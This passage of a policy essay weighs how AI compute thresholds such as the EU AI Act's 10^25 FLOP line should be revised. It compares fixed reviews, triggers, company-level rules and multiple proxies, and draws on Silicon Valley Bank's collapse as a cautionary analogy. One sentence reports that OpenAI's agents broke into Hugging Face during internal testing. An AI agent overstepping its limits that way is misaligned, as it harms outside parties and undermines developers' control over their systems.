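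The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power yet. The AI Act Service Desk's version of Article 51, current to July 27, 2026, still has the original 10^25. EU lawmakers amended other parts of the Act that month through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) but did not change the number.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave a lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission would use those criteria to identify the models that the threshold misses, though giving them a lower priority may be reasonable for a busy office.

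Officials are at least using some of their other powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began.

### When should a threshold change?

A power to revise is more useful if something prompts officials to use it. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compares three approaches.

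One way to keep a compute threshold up to date is to tie it to the largest known training runs, for example by setting it at a tenth of their size. It would then adjust automatically, but developers would find it hard to plan, and the leading companies could influence the number by choosing what to disclose. Officials could instead review the threshold on fixed dates. This gives everyone time to prepare, but AI can change a lot between reviews, and companies could time their projects around them. The researchers lean towards a third approach, in which an expert body monitors the field continuously, and they also suggest a formal review twice a year.

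They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 so that it would pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They had trouble predicting how many models the existing threshold would cover. Across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. A regulator can't sensibly plan its staffing around a range that wide, so frequent reviews are a good idea even if nobody is sure which way the threshold should move.

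They also suggest raising the threshold if evaluations keep finding that the models above it pose little risk. This is risky if nobody evaluates the models below it, because most of the evidence for lowering the threshold would come from finding dangerous models there. Reviews that rely on evaluations of flagged models will therefore tend to push the threshold up. The study also recommends counting how many models the threshold covers and tracking improvements in algorithms, which would help a little, but random checks below the threshold would help more.

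AI regulators could copy a mechanism in EU financial law that triggers a review of thresholds. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and firms whose trading in them passes certain thresholds must put some of them through a clearing house. The Council of the European Union's *Note de transmission* (2026) introduces a Commission regulation that covers both these thresholds and the mechanisms that trigger a review of them. An AI law could likewise require a review of its compute threshold whenever a model below it causes a serious incident or matches the test scores of models that were above it a year earlier. Officials could still leave the threshold unchanged, but they would have to consider changing it.

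SB 53's yearly reviews can lead only to recommendations, so changing California's threshold takes another law. The governor signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and at the recent rate, the largest training runs would grow about fivefold in that time.

### Regulating the company, or using several proxies

A government could regulate frontier AI companies instead of sorting models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists developer-focused rules among the possible alternatives to compute thresholds. The American state laws already partly do this through their revenue test.

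If the duties applied to the whole company, it would have to manage the risks from all its models, including small ones and ones it never releases. Models can cause harm during internal testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company would also find it harder to avoid the law by changing how it trains a model. A company with $10 billion in revenue would still be covered if it switched from large training runs to distillation. The think tank CERRE warns, in *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, that compute thresholds could lock in particular technologies and business models.

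But revenue is also a proxy, and a worse guide to danger than compute, since a start-up with little income can train a very capable model. Regulating companies works best when only a few of them can build dangerous models. If such models become cheaper to build, this approach will miss more and more developers.

Another option is to use several proxies. Under the AI Act's recitals, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks, and compute alone may no longer be a strong enough predictor. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a method for combining many benchmark results into a single measure of capability. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another of its studies, which suggests counting how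 many people use a model.

The first threshold in the example caught 80% of dangerous models and flagged 20% of harmless ones. Suppose a second proxy is equally good and makes its mistakes independently. If either proxy can flag a model, they catch 96% of the dangerous models and flag 36% of the harmless ones. If both must flag it, they catch 64% of the dangerous models but flag 4% of the harmless ones. When the only consequence is a closer look, it makes sense to let either proxy flag a model. A government that wanted to ban models on this evidence should probably require both.

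The real gain would be smaller, because proxies tend to be wrong about the same models. Models trained with more compute usually do better on benchmarks, so if one proxy misses a model, the other is more likely to miss it too. The number of users is a more independent measure, but it mainly indicates how many people a model could affect. All three could miss a small model that designs toxic molecules for six users.

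Combining several proxies also still means setting a rule in advance. Kaplow points out that how detailed a law is and when lawmakers decide its content are separate questions. A formula with ten inputs can be just as out of date as a single number, and officials may find it harder to see why.

### What happened to the $50 billion line?

Revising a threshold can loosen regulation, as happened with American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Size was a proxy for how much damage a bank's failure would do to everyone else. Medium-sized banks complained that the law treated them like Wall Street giants, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it loosened the requirements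 for many of them.

Silicon Valley Bank then grew extremely fast, from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. The bank was well below the new size threshold, which was supposed to identify banks whose failure could do widespread damage. On March 12, the government nevertheless decided that the failure threatened the wider financial system and guaranteed all the bank's deposits.

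People disagree about how much the change in the law contributed to the bank's failure. In an April 2023 review, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers and the Fed's own supervisors. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. But Barr also thought that the looser rules, and pressure on supervisors to be less assertive, had made things worse. The review estimated that in December 2022 the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets required under the old rules. Under the new rules, its first stress test by the Fed wasn't due until 2024.

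Randal Quarles, who held Barr's job when the Fed loosened the rules, rejected this account. So did Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, who put more weight on poor management and supervision. They had some good arguments. Supervisors could already see that the bank was exposed to rising interest rates, and they had the power to act. The Fed's 2022 stress tests assumed very low interest rates in a crisis, so an earlier test might well have missed the problem.

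The change in the threshold probably mattered, but less than the failure to act on the warnings. A 9% shortfall would have been another warning, and the bank might have fixed it and still failed after losing about a quarter of its deposits in a day. Signature Bank and First Republic, which also failed that spring, were between the old and new thresholds too, but neither had a holding company, so the $50 billion threshold wouldn't have applied to them.

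Congress may have been right that a $50 billion threshold was too low for most banks. But size doesn't measure how quickly a bank's customers might leave, and more than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the deposit insurance limit. The Fed's 2019 rules used several other measures alongside size, but not the share of uninsured deposits. An AI regulator that only asks whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP could similarly miss risks that compute doesn't measure.

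### What discretion costs

Congress is considering whether to give officials much more discretion over AI. As Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), there were three major proposals by December 4, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The proposals differ in what else they would allow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

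Discretion can address several of the problems with proxies. An official who can block any dangerous model doesn't have to wait for Congress to change a number, and evaluators inside a company could see models that nobody outside has heard of. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had discretion, and they didn't act in time even though they found many of the bank's problems.

Delay is perhaps the most predictable drawback. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. METR found that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would grow 32-fold before the measures began. The effect of later delays depends on which rules apply while officials are deciding. Under the European designation procedure, a model below the threshold escapes the extra duties until the Commission acts, so delay mainly puts the public at risk. Under the MONITOR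 Act, an advanced model would stay off the market until officials approved it, so delay would mainly hurt its developer and the people who could have used it.

Companies also have reason to influence officials who have discretion, and regulators can end up serving the industry they are supposed to control, which economists call capture. In 2015, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise the $50 billion line and said that banks like his didn't pose a systemic risk. Congress eventually raised it. This doesn't prove that his lobbying caused the change, but it does show that fixed rules aren't immune to capture either. Still, an AI company would find it easier to lobby one regulator about one model than to get a bill through Congress. It would also know far more about the model than the regulator would. Evaluators working inside the company would reduce that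 gap, but they might come to share the company's views. The EU tries to protect the independence of its scientific panel by making experts publish their interests and forbidding them to take instructions from anyone.

Developers also need some idea of what the law will require. Training runs typically take two to six months, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues, so a company could start one below the current threshold and finish it above a new one. The researchers suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect to set future thresholds, based on how fast training compute is growing. The range wouldn't be binding, and officials could still make an emergency change after an unexpected breakthrough. But a company would usually know roughly what the threshold would be before it started training.
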